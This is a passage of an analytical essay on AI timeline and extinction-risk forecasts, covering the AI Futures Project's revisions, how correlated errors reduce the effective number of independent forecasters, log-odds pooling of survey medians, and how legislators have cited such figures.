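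When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the scenario as 80th-percentile fast, meaning that events would probably move more slowly. But the authors gave this less prominence than the title, and added an explanation to the introduction in November 2025.

### How guesses become dates

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the calculations behind the scenario with a larger model, which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than those calculations had. The model relied on METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete. The project estimated how quickly that length doubles and how long it must become before a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI.

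Small differences in the second guess can change the forecast a lot. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year (about 2,000 hours) requires eleven doublings. At four months each, they take 44 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 27 months, and even an infinite number of doublings would take only 40. Nobody can yet tell from the data which pattern will hold. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counted 33 parameters in the model and found that the one that sets this acceleration could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

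In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method that is easier to follow. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If uplift is now u, automated coding needs an uplift of U, and the quantity (uplift − 1) doubles every d months, the wait in months is:

T = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median guesses were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5. Together they imply about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one guess at a time shows how much each affects the result.

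| Guesses | Automated coding |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2, the top of METR's measured range | May 2029 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months, derived from Anthropic's surveys | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32, the full model's median | September 2028 |

The calculation also depends on other people's opinions. Anthropic's surveys suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, but Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought that growth was slower. The forecasters then use their judgement to adjust the model's results. In January 2026 Lifland's forecast date for automated coding was about a year and a half later than the model's, while his date for AI at the level of top experts was a year and a half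 earlier.

Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on uplift, task length and company revenue all gave nearly the same date, but he had chosen the parameters for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The AI Futures Project admits that its authors may have been "subconsciously biased" towards confirming their existing views, and that Lifland had looked at results from the simple model before choosing his uplift parameters. According to the same update, the forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who expects governments to slow it down should expect later dates.

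### Dates that moved both ways

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives an unusually full record of its authors' changes of mind. The table shows the year by which each author thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, where AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The earliest entries are rough reconstructions.

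| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The last row is based on the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Both authors moved their medians about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected.

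Both men gave wide ranges around these medians. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentile dates for superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at virtually everything, were 2027 and 2195. Lifland's were 2028 and 2165. Each saw a 10% chance that superintelligence would take well over a century or never come. A government that planned only for their medians would be unprepared for either end of the range.

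Newspapers made further mistakes that January. The Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". According to the AI Futures Project, The Guardian, The Independent and the Daily Mirror compared the old most likely year with a different kind of figure, the new model output with every parameter set to its median. They also attributed that output to Kokotajlo, although the project's website was showing results based on Lifland's parameters. The project wrote to each publication, and only one replied, denying any error.

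The mistake was still circulating nine months later. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 in January. By Kokotajlo's own record, his median had moved from 2028 to December 2030 since the scenario came out, so the article reported a delay of seven years when the actual delay was under three. It also omitted that he had moved to earlier dates in the meantime.

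A month after that article, the team changed its forecast sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this at less than 4%.

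All the authors now expect AI to become so useful in 2027 that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than stop using it. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The authors checked the new dates with several simple extrapolations, most of which pointed to 2027 and one to mid-2028. But METR's report influenced every author more than anything else did, so if its estimate is too high, their forecasts are probably all too early.

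### A survey of 421 forecasters

A survey by AI Digest, a site that Lifland co-founded, tested how well people with a similar outlook forecast AI a year ahead. AI Digest recruited 421 people, mainly through X and its newsletter, to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, scored their answers in a post written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

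About 73% of respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence, as AI Impacts defines it, by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, about twice the share in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
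|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
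| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were very close. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% around the time the survey opened, which made the later forecasts easier. The least accurate benchmark forecasts were for Cybench, a hacking test. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on it because those scores would attract scrutiny.

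Respondents did worse on AI's effects in the world. They underestimated revenue by nearly half, partly because the $4.7 billion starting figure they saw was out of date. The true figure was about $6.4 billion, but many of them assumed that revenue would at most triple, which would still give only $19.2 billion. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and it did. They had doubted that AI could give non-experts much help with biological weapons.

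These people were among the most bullish about AI, and they still underestimated how quickly it would earn money. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so their accuracy is little help in judging whose long-range views are right. FRI's tournament had a similar result.

### What a small team can do better

The best argument for small teams is their forecasting record. According to Longterm Wiki, Samotsvety won the Foretell and INFER competition in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and Lifland is first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One experienced Metaculus user compared scores and judged Lifland about as accurate as the site's whole community. Knowing the field well also seems to have helped lately. Todd found that the heads of AI companies, who know the field best and have the most to gain from optimism, were only slightly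 too optimistic over the past 18 months.

The AI Futures Project's record is harder to judge because the project does most of the grading itself. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put progress on the numerical predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. A critic at the blog Second Thoughts noted that AI's uplift to software research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point, and that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. One of the scenario's authors replied that company revenue had since overtaken the prediction. By November the team put AI's contribution to the pace of progress five months ahead of the scenario.

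Small teams can also spend far longer on a question than someone filling in a survey, and can publish how they got their answer. The AI Futures Project lets anyone change the parameters of its model online. In 2025, titotal wrote a long critique of the model behind *AI 2027*. Lifland accepted some of the points and promised changes, and that July he moved his median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. Nobody could have criticised Samotsvety's 25% in the same way, because the team published the numbers without the members' reasons.

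A weakness of small teams is that a few people determine the result. If Samotsvety had consisted only of the five members with weaker ties to effective altruism, its published figure would have been 14%. Members of a small team also influence one another. Lifland has written that in 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people in AI safety were selected for holding them. In mid-2024 he moved his median from 2038 to 2035, and he thinks this was at least partly because of "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines".

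Some of the same people also worked on other published forecasts. Lifland collected Samotsvety's forecasts and contributed one, co-wrote *AI 2027* and co-founded the organisation behind the AI Digest survey, so a reader who cites all three as separate sources is relying on his work each time. Cotra, whose judgement Lifland ranked above his own team's, came third in the AI Digest survey. Lifland and Kokotajlo have both forecast AI timelines on Metaculus. Molly Hickman, another of the eleven, worked on the data analysis for FRI's tournament, according to Hadshar, though that is a different role from supplying a forecast.

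## How far the forecasters overlap and how many independent opinions they represent

The forecaster pools behind seven widely quoted probabilities of AI catastrophe or human extinction add up to about 3,500 people. A pool is the set of people whose answers go into one published figure. The table lists these seven pools, followed by two that forecast the arrival of AGI.

| Pool | People | How they came to answer | Event | Median or combined forecast |
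|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 | published at one of six AI venues and replied to an email | AI causes extinction or disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 88 | volunteers with accurate past forecasts | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 29 | volunteers whom FRI judged to be expert | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
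| LEAP experts, 2026 | probably a little over 200 | accepted FRI's invitation | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | about 1,800 | opened an account | extinction from any cause before 2100 | 1% |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | 11 | belonged to the team | misaligned AI takeover by 2100, if no catastrophe comes first | 25% |
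| Summit guests, 2026 | 59 | leaders of work on existential risk | extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |
| Metaculus, November 2026 | about 1,900 | opened an account | general AI | April 2030 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2026 | 2 | work on the AI Futures Project | AGI | about mid-2029 and mid-2033 |

The total of 3,500 people overstates the number of independent opinions. Some people may have answered in more than one pool, and some took their opinion from someone else. Others learned about the subject from the same few reports, or belong to a profession or social circle whose members tend to make the same mistakes.

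### People who answer in more than one pool

Eli Lifland is the clearest case of overlap, since he has forecast for Samotsvety, the AI Futures Project and Metaculus. Outsiders can't check AI Impacts' respondents for similar overlap because the published data contain no names.

How much this matters depends on the sizes of the pools. Suppose that m people belong to both of two pools, which have n₁ and n₂ members, and make the same error each time. If everyone's errors are otherwise unrelated, the correlation between the errors of the two averages is:

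m / √(n₁ × n₂)

A correlation of 0 between two forecasts' errors means that knowing one error doesn't help predict the other, and a correlation of 1 means that the errors always move together. If two members of Samotsvety were among Metaculus' 1,800 forecasters, and Metaculus weighted everyone equally, the correlation would be about 0.01, which is negligible.

Overlap matters more between small panels that draw on the same community. FRI recruited from the small community of superforecasters for both its tournament and LEAP. If 40 of LEAP's 60 superforecasters had also been among the tournament's 88 (the 40 is invented), the correlation between the two panels would be about 0.55. Some of their agreement would then be people agreeing with their own earlier answers.

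### People who take their opinion from someone else

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, suspected that few people who state a date for AGI have worked it out themselves. People then treat one another's dates as separate evidence when, Clarke wrote, all of it "stems from the same (e.g.) ten people".

Clarke then asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong to name the three sources they deferred to most on AI timelines. To defer is to move towards someone's view because of who holds it, without assessing their reasons. Clarke and McCaffary (2023) reported the answers of 91 people from October 2022 in *Deference on AI timelines*. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had forecast AI by comparing the computing power it needs with biological benchmarks such as the brain. Each was named at least twice as often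 as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy came next, well ahead of the rest.

Even these few forecasters are not fully independent. Clarke and McCaffary thought that Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano relied on similar assumptions, so they counted the three as one group in a second version of the results.

The survey is limited because anyone could take part, it asked about dates rather than catastrophe, and it came before ChatGPT. It probably also understates how much respondents deferred to others. One reader suspected that people like to say they have an "inside view", meaning an opinion they formed themselves. Another pointed out that someone who hears a date together with technical reasons may credit the reasons when the speaker's reputation persuaded them. One respondent, who couldn't remember whether they had claimed an inside view, admitted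 that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had influenced their thinking through the people around them.

A commenter on Clarke's original post recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people said AI was about to reach a certain milestone. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. The commenter spoke to a couple of them and traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but the people repeating his opinion had given the commenter no more reason to believe it than Hassabis alone would have.

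Some forecasters try to keep their own opinions separate from other people's. In the discussion of *Broad timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one forecaster reported stating probabilities close to their own view, before adjusting for anyone else's, to avoid "deference cascades". They still found it hard to separate their view from others' because it came from talking to many people. Adjusting for other people's views can change a probability considerably, as it did Hinton's.

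### Shared reports and shared circles

Forecasters who reason independently can still share an error if they start from the same material. Samotsvety's members all worked from Carlsmith's report. The AI Futures Project's model and one of LEAP's forecasts both use METR's measure of the tasks AI can complete, so a flaw in that measure would affect both.

Forecasters who borrow a method can also copy its errors. In 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal thinks the most likely mistake was ignoring the links between stages, since a candidate who gets through one is more likely to get through the next. Anyone who borrowed Silver's method would have got the same low number. People who estimate AI risk often multiply the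 probabilities of several steps too, so their readers could pick up a similar mistake.

Most AI researchers are less exposed to this material. The majority of respondents in Field's survey were barely familiar with AI safety terms, so they are unlikely to have taken their opinions from the field's main reports. Their errors may be largely unrelated to those of safety researchers, though AI researchers could still make similar errors to one another.

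Field's paper also repeats AI Impacts' finding that roughly 40% of respondents saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, so a reader who sees the figure in both places could easily count one survey twice.

The best measurements of shared social circles are FRI's counts of tournament participants and LEAP panellists with ties to effective altruism. These counts show who might have influenced whom, but they don't measure how similar the forecasters' errors are.

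A shared temperament could bias forecasters in the same direction, as a shared social circle could. The Forecasting Research Institute found that tournament participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. The technical evidence on these three subjects has little in common, so part of each estimate may reflect how dangerous a person finds the world in general. If so, a pool of mostly anxious or mostly calm people would err in one direction even if its members had never met.

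### Calculating the effective number

A simple model shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, and person i answers:

xᵢ = T + S + pᵢ

T is the right answer. For a one-off event such as extinction, it stands for the probability that a perfect reasoner with today's evidence would give. S is the shared error, which everyone in the pool makes, and pᵢ is the person's own error. The average of all the answers is:

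T + S + (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n

Let A be the variance of the shared error and B the variance of each personal error. The variance is the average squared size of an error, taken over all the errors that might have occurred. Assume that personal errors centre on zero and are unrelated to one another and to S. The sum of n such errors has a variance of nB, and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves B/n. The error variance of the average is therefore:

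V = A + B/n

Adding people shrinks only the second term. With a million people in the pool, V is still about A.

The correlation between two people's errors is the shared part of the total variance, r = A/(A + B). In terms of r, the same result is:

V = (A + B) × [1 + (n − 1)r]/n

If m people had errors of the same size but completely unrelated, the variance of their average would be (A + B)/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of independent opinions, meaning how many fully independent forecasters would produce an average as reliable as the pool's:

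m = n/[1 + (n − 1)r]

| People in the pool | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (Samotsvety) | 11 | 10 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| 29 (tournament AI experts) | 29 | 23 | 7.6 | 3.1 |
| 88 (tournament superforecasters) | 88 | 47 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| 1,321 (AI Impacts) | 1,321 | 93 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

If the correlation between respondents' errors, r, is 0.1, AI Impacts' 1,321 respondents count as about 10 independent people. If r is 0.3, they count as about 3. The effective number can never exceed 1/r, so doubling the survey would barely raise it. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect, makes the effective number less than a tenth of the actual number of respondents. The formula is for means, and most published figures are medians, but a shared error shifts both by the same amount.

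These values of r are only illustrations. Measuring r requires many questions with known answers, and there are none for human extinction. FRI could estimate r for short-range AI questions from the ones that have already resolved, but the correlation for extinction might be quite different.

Economists have been able to measure r in their own field. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, applied the same formula to a long-running American survey that has had about 40 professional forecasters since 1990. They compared forecasts made between 1968 and 2023 with the actual figures and estimated r at 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. At those values, 40 forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones for growth and 1.6 for inflation. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first five to ten forecasters.

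Those correlations are probably higher than the ones that matter for AI risk. Economists' errors include the effects of events that nobody could have foreseen, which throw off every forecast, whereas T in the model already excludes those effects. The economists still show that qualified people who submit separate forecasts can be wrong in the same direction. Diebold and colleagues also prove that the formula holds even when the correlation differs between pairs of forecasters, as long as r is a suitable average over all the pairs.

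The general result goes back to at least 1985, when Clemen and Winkler showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on their precision "tend to be remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, explained intuitively why one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

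A high effective number doesn't make a pool accurate. Take two large pools that both have a shared variance of 1. In the first, the personal variance is 9, so r is 0.1 and the effective number approaches 10. In the second, the personal variance is 2.33, so r is 0.3 and the effective number is about 3. Both averages have an error variance of about 1, so they are equally reliable. The first pool has the higher effective number because its members are worse forecasters individually, with larger personal errors for averaging to cancel.

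### Why disagreement within a pool does not reveal shared error

AI Impacts' respondents disagreed widely, and so did the tournament's superforecasters, but the people in each group could still share a mistake. The true value and any shared error are the same for everyone, so they cancel out when the pool's average is subtracted from an answer. An answer's distance from the average therefore depends only on personal errors.

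Suppose the right answer is 2%, and five people say 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 3%. Five others have the same individual errors but also share an error of ten percentage points, so they say 11%, 11.5%, 12%, 12.5% and 13%. Both groups have the same spread and therefore the same calculated margin of error. Without knowing the right answer, a reader couldn't tell from the estimates alone which group is more accurate.

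An experiment in Zurich shows that people can share an error without contact. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students to estimate six facts about Switzerland (*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*). The first answers, given alone, varied enormously, but the median was too low for all six. The border with Italy is 734 kilometres long, but the median answer was 300. Police recorded 9,272 assaults in 2006, and the median answer was 4,000.

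The wording of a question can also push everyone's answers in the same direction. In FRI's survey of the public, changing the format and examples lowered the median enormously. Anyone who saw only one version would have taken the differences between answers for ordinary disagreement, but as titotal observes, at least one of the two medians must be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

titotal also describes a habit that many people could share. Someone who knows little about a risk may feel that it would be arrogant to be 99% sure it won't happen, and so says 5%. For a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years, that answer would be about 700 times the scientific estimate of one in 14,000. If the same habit lies behind the 5% from AI Impacts' least engaged respondents, surveying more of them would not correct the error.

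### What happens when people see one another's answers

In the rest of the Zurich experiment, students answered each question four more times. Between rounds they saw either nothing, the average answer of their group of twelve, or all twelve answers. Lorenz and colleagues paid them for accuracy, so they gained nothing by conforming.

Students who saw other people's answers moved closer together, but the group became hardly any more accurate. The right answer also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, or outside it. Even so, these students became more confident than students who had not seen any other answers. A government that consulted such a group would find its advisers confident and in close agreement, but their estimate would be hardly better than if they had not seen each other's answers.

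AI Impacts' respondents answered alone, like the students in the first round. Metaculus users and LEAP's panellists can see other people's forecasts, so the forecasts within each group could converge in the same way.

But the students saw only numbers and could not ask why somebody had given a very different answer. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) calls the Zurich result surprising and cites an earlier study by Rowe, Wright and McColl, in which people who received statistics or arguments from others became more accurate than people who received nothing. According to *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), whether influence helps or harms in general is an "ill-defined" question, because the result depends on how varied and accurate the group is at the start.

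The Zurich data contain a small example of influence making guesses more accurate. A few students had guessed far too high, which put the displayed average well above most answers. Most students had guessed too low, so seeing that average moved them slightly nearer to the truth.

Discussion can therefore improve a forecast even while it reduces the number of independent opinions. If eleven forecasters have a shared variance of 1 and a personal variance of 9, their effective number is 5.5 and the error variance of their average is about 1.8. If discussion then corrects many individual mistakes and a little of the shared one, the personal variance might fall to 1 and the shared variance to 0.81. The effective number would drop to 2, but the error variance of their average would halve to about 0.9. Samotsvety's weekly meetings may have had this effect, or they may have spread one member's mistake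 to the other ten, and the published numbers are consistent with either.

### When another expert adds evidence

*Experts*, by the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), considers how a layperson should react when many experts agree. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once a listener knows the guru's opinion, the agreement of a thousand followers gives no further evidence for it, even though each follower is right just as often as the guru. The same goes for a rumour heard from four people who all picked it up uncritically.

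Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let H be a claim, such as "AGI will arrive before 2035", let X mean that one expert believes it, and let Y mean that a second expert does too. The odds of H should then be multiplied by:

[P(X if H is true) / P(X if H is false)] × [P(Y if X and H is true) / P(Y if X and H is false)]

Suppose a listener thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. The first expert would believe the claim 60% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false, so learning that this expert believes it doubles the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. If the second expert repeats the first one's opinion 80% of the time, whether or not the claim is true, that agreement adds no evidence and the listener should stay at 33%. But if the second expert checks the reasoning, and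 agrees 90% of the time when the claim is true and 45% when it is false, the odds double again and the listener should move to 50%.

Goldman accepts that the second expert can add evidence even after hearing the first expert's reasons, by looking for objections and finding that they fail. By that standard, a member of Samotsvety who tested Carlsmith's argument step by step adds more than one who skimmed it and accepted the conclusion. A small group whose members check one another can even provide more evidence than a larger one whose members don't. In Goldman's example, creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them.

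In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Goldman's own formula does allow followers to add some evidence. If people are good at choosing whom to trust, they are more likely to follow an expert who is right than one who is wrong, which puts the second ratio above 1. So Cotra's popularity in Clarke's survey may be some evidence that her forecasts deserved attention, though much weaker evidence than if the same number of people had reached her date independently.

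Well-informed people should give similar answers, so agreement also doesn't prove copying. A hundred people who read the same accurate thermometer will all give the same correct temperature. The r in the formula is the correlation between people's errors, not between their answers. Telling good shared evidence from a shared mistake requires comparing the answers with what happens.

Forecasts of AI's capabilities have been compared with outcomes, and the tournament's two groups and LEAP's panellists all underestimated progress. Forecasters from different backgrounds evidently shared this error. No comparison can yet show whether they also share an error about AI's danger, or whether they overestimate or underestimate it.

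### Combining four pools

Correlation matters between pools as well as within them. The table at the start includes medians of 0.38% (tournament superforecasters), 3% (tournament AI experts), 5% (AI Impacts) and 25% (Samotsvety). One way to combine them is to average their log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so that doubling the odds has the same effect whether they are small or large.

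| Median | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.0038 | −5.57 |
| 3% | 0.031 | −3.48 |
| 5% | 0.053 | −2.94 |
| 25% | 0.333 | −1.10 |
| Average | 0.038 | −3.27 |

The average of the four log-odds corresponds to a probability of about 3.7%. Their standard deviation is 1.84, so if the pools were independent, the standard error of the average would be 1.84/√4, or 0.92. One standard error either side of the average gives a range of 1.5% to 8.7%.

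If the pools' errors are correlated, the range has to be wider to account for the error they share. The spread between pools, like the spread among forecasters within a pool, reflects only the error that isn't shared.

| Correlation between pools | Effective number of pools | Range of one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.5% to 8.7% |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.8% to 15% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.5% to 23% |

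If the correlation is 0.5, the range is nearly as wide as the gap between the lowest and highest medians, and consulting four pools instead of one would have narrowed the answer very little.

The 3.7% is only the result of a calculation, not an estimate, because the four medians are for different events and periods. Some of the spread between them therefore comes from differences between the questions and would remain even if every pool judged its own question perfectly.

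The average also depends on which pools an analyst includes. Adding the summit guests' 25% as a fifth pool raises it from 3.7% to 5.5%. But many of the guests belong to the same circles as Samotsvety's more worried members, and the question the guests answered covered extinction from any cause. An analyst could move the average in either direction just by splitting a like-minded community into more pools.

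Pools with medians of 0.38% and 25% disagree far too much to be one echo chamber. The tournament's forecasters were also plainly not repeating the numbers of Toby Ord, a philosopher prominent in effective altruism. Ord had guessed that AI was 100 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe within a century (10% against 0.1%). The superforecasters' median for extinction by AI was only about five times their median for extinction by nuclear war. The tournament's nuclear specialists put extinction by nuclear war at 0.55%, more than five times Ord's figure, even though Ord was counting a broader range of disasters.

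But the pools could also disagree because each has its own shared error. Large random samples from a single population would give nearly the same median answer to the same question. Some of the gap between these pools comes from their different questions. The rest must come from something the members of each pool have in common, such as how they were recruited, what they had read or whom they knew. Adding members to a pool doesn't remove the errors its members share, so the number of distinct groups matters more than the number of people.

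Counting the independent groups requires judgement. Conference authors, superforecasters and people who work on AI risk have fairly separate backgrounds. Samotsvety and the AI Futures Project overlap with the last two groups. LEAP adds economists and policy staff, who are poorly represented elsewhere, but it also includes people with ties to effective altruism. Metaculus probably attracts people from all these groups. On this count, the 3,500 people represent perhaps three to five largely independent opinions about the danger, and some of those opinions may share the error about speed.

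## How much weight policymakers should give these figures

Senator Bernie Sanders's March 2026 bill takes its figure for the risk of human extinction from one person, Geoffrey Hinton, and cites none of the large forecaster pools. Some critics think governments should ignore all such probabilities, because nobody can justify them to people who disagree. Governments still have to decide how much to spend on the danger, though, and some of those decisions would be the same whichever figure they used.

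### How officials have used the figures

Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop companies from building or upgrading large AI data centres until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and electricity bills. Its findings open with ten warnings from experts and business leaders, mostly about jobs. The only probability of extinction among them is Hinton's "10 to 20 percent chance".

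Hinton did give this range, but Sanders left out the reasons, everyone else's estimates and the period it covers, which the news site Common Dreams gives as three decades. Sanders also left out that Hinton's own impression of the risk is higher, and that the range is lower because it allows for other people's opinions. Nothing in the bill, including the moratorium, depends on the number. PBS News' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

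In 2026, Sanders put the same range to a panel that included two Chinese experts. In Pekingnology's transcript, he asks whether people like Hinton exaggerate when they give a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Citizen Portal's *Expert witness warns unregulated AI could pose catastrophic risk*, which seems to summarise the same discussion, reports a panellist's reply that the risk is probably "a lot higher than 20%". But the panellist was estimating the risk that "we basically end civilization as we know it", which many people could survive, so his figure is not a probability of extinction. He cited a recent conference paper by his own team, so this figure also came from a single source.

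In a press release supporting SB 1047, his 2024 AI safety bill, California State Senator Scott Wiener cited "a recent survey" in which 70% of AI researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority and 73% expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. The release doesn't name the survey, but it was probably AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which asked both questions. If so, the release presented the answers of the 15% who responded as the views of "AI researchers". Respondents were also rating how much priority or concern these problems deserve, not estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

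The case for SB 1047 did not depend on a probability of extinction by AI. The bill covered "critical harm", which included cyberattacks that did $500 million of damage, so legislators could support it even if they thought extinction was impossible. In its analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection relied on open letters to show that experts took the danger seriously.

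### The argument that governments should ignore them

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policymakers should not use these figures. They start from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, limits the freedom of the people who would have used them. If its reason is a 10% chance of extinction, it should explain to them where the 10% came from.

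Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to give a probability of AI catastrophe. One is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do. Insurers have to decide which drivers count as similar, but that choice might change an estimate by only about 20%. People have proposed comparing extinction by AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

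A forecaster can also calculate a risk from a model, as scientists do for catastrophic asteroid impacts, which they have never observed. Thousands of small impacts show how quickly the frequency falls as the size increases. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The danger from AI depends on future technology and politics, and no model of those has comparable support.

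Narayanan and Kapoor reject the remaining reason to trust forecasters, their past accuracy, because someone who predicts elections well has not shown any skill at predicting extinction. They add that ordinary scoring can't reveal that a forecaster overestimates the probability of rare events. In their example, forecaster F always gives the true probability, and G does the same but never goes below 1%. F is better, but their forecasts differ only on the 1% of events with a true probability below 1%, and only slightly on those. If e is G's minimum, F's average advantage is roughly e² with the logarithmic score and e³ with the Brier score. Luck causes much larger differences, so the number of forecasts needed to tell F and G apart grows as 1/e⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/e⁶ for the Brier score. When e is 1%, that is about a hundred million and a trillion forecasts, respectively.

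These numbers are so large because F and G forecast different sets of events, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If both forecast the same events and an analyst compared only those with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand events would be enough for the logarithmic score. Larger exaggerations would take fewer events to detect. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 events that really have a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5%.

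Governments could therefore find out who overestimates the probability of rare events in general. AI systems might make this easy, since Alexander reports that they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But he also says researchers still need to learn how much that skill declines on other kinds of questions. The objection that extinction by AI is unlike anything in anyone's forecasting record is therefore much stronger than the objection about scoring.

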